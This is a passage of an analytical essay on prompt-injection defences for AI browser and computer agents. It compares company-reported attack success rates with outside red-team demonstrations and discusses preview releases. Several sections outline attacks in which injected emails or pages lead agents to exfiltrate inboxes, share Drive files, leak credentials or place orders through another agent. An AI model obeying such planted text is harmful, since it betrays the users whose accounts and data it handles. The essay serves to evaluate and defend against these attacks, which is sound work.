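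Auto mode caught all 29, but the fallbacks make the September rates harder to compare with earlier ones. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, yet Mythos 5 scored 29.7% without safeguards in June and Fable 5 scored 6.04% in September. The different environments and the fallbacks may both have contributed to the gap. The September figures are no longer Anthropic's latest. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the next version on 9 November, and its system card has a prompt injection section, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

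The probes have helped less for computer agents. Anthropic tests these agents with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. In May, Anthropic reported that safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, and that it still succeeded at least once in about half the scenarios. In September, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and adding probes did not change that rate, so the improvement seems to have come from the models.

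Anthropic also corrected some of its computer-use figures after Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" for the newest models had thinking on. Using results from the correct setting, Anthropic revised Opus 5's rate without thinking or probes from 0.39% to 3.57%.

Gray Swan's benchmark, which covers coding, tools and computer use but not browsing, allows some comparison between companies. In July, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan then enlarged the benchmark from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, and Opus 5's rate rose to 4.8%. On the larger set, the rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for the best model from another company. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the others may have had some, so Anthropic's lead on this benchmark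 looks real.

The results changed most in coding, where Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reported that against Opus 5 with thinking on, the old version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the new one in 90.93%. Probes reduced the new version's success rate to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers the test unrealistically generous to the attacker, because Shade trained on the same scenarios and a real attacker making hundreds of attempts would risk detection. It still plans to use the stronger version as the attacker in its main coding test.

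## Outside assessment of the figures and of the decision to release previews

### Whether a low success rate is enough

Willison called the 11.2% attack success rate that Anthropic reported for its August 2025 pilot "a catastrophic failure rate". He had trouble imagining how releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. But he credited Anthropic with spending most of its announcement on the risks, and called its approach "the most open-eyed I've seen yet".

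The lower rates published since then don't fully answer his objection. After Atlas launched that October, Willison (2025) wrote in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that in application security "99% is a failing grade". Attackers look for the 1% that works and can reuse it once they find it, whereas most users would rarely notice if an agent failed at random on 1% of pages. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had written that adversaries would "spend significant time and resources" on fooling the agent, and Willison saw this as the reason guardrails couldn't solve the problem.

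OpenAI responds that prompt injection resembles scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. People keep using email even though phishing sometimes works, partly because filters and bank checks make most attempts unprofitable. OpenAI is optimistic that a "rapid response loop" can keep reducing the real-world risk (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Willison liked this part of the plan. OpenAI can watch its whole user base for new attacks, so a successful one should not work for long, although it would still harm its first victims.

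The comparison with scams is weaker in one respect, because people differ in which scams they fall for, while all of an agent's users rely on the same few models. An injection that works on one user will therefore probably work on many others. One update can also protect everyone, so the harm depends largely on whether the company notices an attack before it has spread. An attacker who quietly copies a few inboxes may go unnoticed for a long time.

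Confirmations and watch mode are supposed to help with attacks the model misses. Willison thinks it's unfair to make users responsible for these security decisions. He also tried Atlas on GitHub and an online banking site, and it kept working after he switched to another application, even though watch mode should have paused it. He tested only two sites, a day after launch, but OpenAI was already describing watch mode as a protection.

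In December 2025, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. He compared prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a website expects ordinary data. Developers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such boundary, because it only predicts the next token, or piece of text, from all the text so far. He concluded that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, and that a language model may not be a good choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

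His main advice was to limit the damage with fixed rules that don't depend on a model's judgement. One rule he found attractive is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent that had just read a stranger's email then couldn't forward the user's confidential messages, however persuasive the email was, but it also couldn't do much of what people want from an inbox assistant.

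Researchers at Duke, Stanford and Berkeley have built a less drastic safeguard, described in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It labels each piece of information with the website it came from, and keeps the label when the agent summarises or rewrites the information. If the agent tries to enter the information on a different site, the browser stops and asks the user. In BrowserOS, an open-source browser agent, the safeguard cut leaks in the researchers' test from a large share of runs to none, and added 2% to 6% to the running time. But the user can still approve a harmful transfer, and an agent that often moves information between sites for good reasons would often interrupt the user to ask.

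Willison, David C and OpenAI agree that prompt injection is unlikely to go away, so the dispute is mostly about how much risk to accept. That depends on both the attack success rate and what the agent can access. A 1% rate may be acceptable for an agent that compares prices while logged out, but it is much harder to defend for one that can read all of someone's email and send messages for them, especially if nobody is watching.

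### Whether the companies' tests predict what outsiders find

The security researcher Johann Rehberger paid $200 for a month of access to Operator in 2025. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, he describes getting it to leak a private email address from Hacker News and a home address and phone number from Booking.com, where he had logged into accounts on both sites. The monitor caught some of his attempts, but when he tried refined versions a few days later, they often worked at first. His demonstrations stopped working about two weeks after he reported them to OpenAI. That's reasonably quick, but much slower than the one-day monitor update that OpenAI described after its own red teaming.

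LayerX, a browser security company, tested six AI browsers and extensions, including Atlas and Anthropic's Claude extension. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that LayerX got all six agents to act as if they were playing a game, and that all six copied login credentials from a harmless test file and sent them to the attacker. LayerX published this in June 2026, but according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers*, LayerX had reported the attack to the developers in October 2025. The result therefore mostly describes Atlas in its first days and Claude's extension during its pilot.

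Zenity Labs, the research arm of another security company, demonstrated the most damaging attack on Claude in Chrome. A user asked Claude to summarise recent emails, one of which contained an injection. Zenity Labs reports that the attack could copy the inbox, share every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker, and take over accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai. The initial injection worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting. Much of the damage depended on Claude's ability to run JavaScript in pages where the user was logged in.

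SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes two more of Zenity's demonstrations, in which Atlas sent phishing messages to all of a user's WhatsApp contacts and arranged an Amazon order to the attacker's address. OpenAI had restricted the agent from clicking the final purchase button, but the restriction didn't cover purchases made through a second agent, and Atlas got Amazon's own AI assistant to place the order.

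Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington examined seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one website from reading another. They showed that in Atlas's agent mode, a malicious page could steal content from another site embedded in it, and an embedded page could steal content from the page around it. Claude for Chrome had the access such an attack would need but refused their simple injection. They weren't trying to write a sophisticated one, so the refusal is little evidence that Claude for Chrome would resist a determined attacker. They recommended that people avoid agentic browsers for now, though the university's announcement adds that the systems "may get there in time".

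The companies responded very differently to these reports:

| Researchers | Agent | When they told the company | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger | Operator | 2025 | The attack stopped working after about two weeks |
| LayerX | Atlas | October 2025 | OpenAI fixed it, according to LayerX |
| LayerX | Claude extension | October 2025 | Anthropic tried to fix it, but LayerX says the patch failed |
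| Zenity Labs | Claude in Chrome | December 2025 and January 2026 | Anthropic closed the first report as "informative" and ruled the second ineligible for its disclosure programme |
| Zenity | Atlas | January 2026 | OpenAI acknowledged it; still unpatched when Zenity published |
| Roesner and Kohlbrenner | Atlas | More than 60 days before publication | OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end injection attack |
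| Roesner and Kohlbrenner | Claude for Chrome | More than 60 days before publication | Anthropic had not replied by publication |

Zenity wrote that the Claude vulnerabilities "persist to this day", but did not report testing them against auto mode. Auto mode's action classifier might block these attacks, since sharing a whole Drive folder is far from what a user means by "summarise my emails".

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw, published by Manifold Security in July 2026, through which another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar, because Claude's extension didn't check that a click had come from the user. This was an ordinary software bug, which Anthropic could fix without making the model any better at recognising injections, although Constantin groups it with other attacks on agents as the same underlying flaw.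 An attack success rate for prompt injection wouldn't include it, even though it could expose the same data.

These demonstrations show that an attack was possible, but they don't measure how often it would succeed. Researchers may try many versions and publish the one that worked. Security companies also have a commercial interest in alarming results. LayerX, for example, advertises its own product's support for Atlas. The university researchers don't sell a browser defence, but they disclosed gifts from Microsoft, which makes one of the seven browsers. The demonstrations may still be valid, but these are reasons to look for independent measurements.

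The best early comparison is *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025), from Ohio State University. It gave computer agents ordinary jobs, such as installing software, that required finding instructions in a forum, chat or shared document. The attacker could plant text only where users normally post it. The attacks tried to steal, delete or disrupt things on the user's computer, and a program checked whether they had succeeded. Each of the 864 cases in the full benchmark starts the agent at the page containing the injection. The researchers also ran 50 of the most successful attacks from the beginning of the task, so the agent had to find the page itself.

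| Agent | Full benchmark | 50 high-risk tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, with a user who stops every flagged attack | 7.6% | 10% |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 30.9% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | — | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | — | 50% |

Operator was clearly safer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but mainly because of its checks. These cut the attack success rate from 31% to 7.6%, provided the user responded to every one. If the checks had caught 99% of attacks, as the monitor did in OpenAI's own test, the rate would have fallen below 1%. OpenAI was right that the monitor mattered more than the model, but the monitor performed much worse against these attacks than in OpenAI's test.

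The 83% for Opus 4.5 is not directly comparable with the 1.4% that Anthropic published for the same model, because Liao and colleagues tested Claude's computer-use tool rather than the Chrome extension and selected the attacks that had worked best on earlier agents. Greater capability also raised the rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the injection in 15 of the 50 tasks, while Opus 4.5 failed to reach it in only two and was better at finishing what the attacker wanted. Opus 4.6 was just as capable but recognised the injection in half the tasks, whereas Opus 4.5 did so in only three tasks. The attacks still succeeded in every task where Opus 4.6 didn't recognise them.

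The study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to providing an independent rate for Atlas. In each run, a user first had the agent handle private information on an imitation of a site such as a bank or pharmacy. The user then gave it a harmless task on another imitation site, where an attacker had planted an injection. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent entered exactly the information the attacker wanted. Their counts for Atlas add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs, or 66%. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, where an attacker can control the whole page, and in 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages.

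OpenAI has published no comparable rate for Atlas. Its closest test measured theft of data already in the conversation, and ChatGPT agent failed it 22% of the time in July 2025. Atlas failed the outside test about three times as often, even though it used a newer model and the researchers wrote the attacks by hand without tuning them against it. The sites and attacks were different, so Atlas wasn't necessarily less resistant than ChatGPT agent, but the 22% rate would have been a poor forecast of Atlas's result. The researchers did not test Claude in Chrome, but they tested Perplexity's Comet browser with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It leaked in 92 of 150 runs, so the choice between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may not have mattered much here.

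*FrontierBreach*, a more recent comparison by the security company PromptArmor, covers office tasks rather than browsing. In its tests, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 33.3% of cases and against Claude Opus 5 in 10.0%. For the newer models, the rates were 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, each plus or minus about four percentage points, so neither company has a clear lead. This agrees quite well with the Gray Swan results the companies published.

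The companies' tests therefore seem better at showing which models are more resistant than at predicting how often an outsider's attack will succeed. This is roughly what one would expect, because a more resistant model tends to do better against many kinds of attack, while the success rate depends heavily on who wrote the attacks and what the agent was doing.

### Whether previews limited the harm

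SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic wanted to use the pilot to test its defences in real browsing, learn about unsafe behaviour by users and improve its classifiers. Anthropic said at the time that it still had vulnerabilities to fix before making the extension generally available. With 1,000 testers, even a serious failure would reach few people, and staff could look into individual cases.

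OpenAI released its agent "preview" much more widely, opening Atlas's agent mode to every Plus, Pro and Business user on launch day. Two days later, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) reported experts' warnings that attackers could turn the assistant against its users and steal sensitive data or even drain bank accounts. The "preview" label may have led users to expect problems, but it did little to limit how many people could encounter them.

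A small pilot, however, may teach a company little about real attackers. If one user in 10,000 encountered a real injection each month, a group of 1,000 would encounter one about every ten months, which is longer than Anthropic's pilot lasted before wider release. Criminals also have little reason to write attacks for a product that only 1,000 people use. A company can still learn from such a pilot how often classifiers raise false alarms, which sites people visit and whether they read confirmation requests, but it has to expose many more people to see many real attacks.

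Previews also let outsiders test the agents, which is probably their best-documented benefit. Rehberger could test Operator because anyone in the United States could buy access, and LayerX reported its attack on Atlas within days of the launch. OpenAI apparently fixed both problems. But outside testing only protects later users if the company acts on the reports, and Anthropic's handling of Zenity's reports weakens its case for gradual release. Anthropic closed the first report a month after Zenity sent it, when the extension was already open to all paid plans.

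The objection to previews is that users carry the risk while the company learns. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that it was reasonable to doubt whether "the tradeoff makes sense for everyday users right now". Warnings, such as the one in Claude for Chrome that began "HIGH RISK", shift some of the responsibility to users. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people don't reliably notice or act on such messages.

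Anthropic still relies heavily on users to protect themselves. It recommends not using Claude in Chrome on sensitive sites, and suggests a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. Following this advice greatly reduces what an attacker can steal. But Anthropic also promotes the extension for working in internal dashboards and vendor portals with the user's existing logins, and some of those will be sensitive. Organisations can enforce a list of approved sites for their staff, while individual subscribers have to judge each site themselves.

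Some evidence supports Anthropic's argument that browser agents were coming anyway. Perplexity and several smaller companies were already offering them, and LayerX says Perplexity closed its report without acting and three smaller vendors never replied. If cautious companies had stayed out, some of their users might have ended up with less protection. This is a good argument for releasing something, but it doesn't explain why so many subscribers had to get Atlas's agent mode on the first day.

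Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many real attacks its users encountered during a preview, or how many succeeded. This makes it hard to check whether the companies learned anything from the previews that they couldn't have learned from laboratory tests. The improvements they have documented come mostly from testing by automated attackers and hired red-teamers, which didn't require a public preview. Even a rough count of confirmed injections per million browsing sessions would help, although it would miss any attack that nobody noticed.
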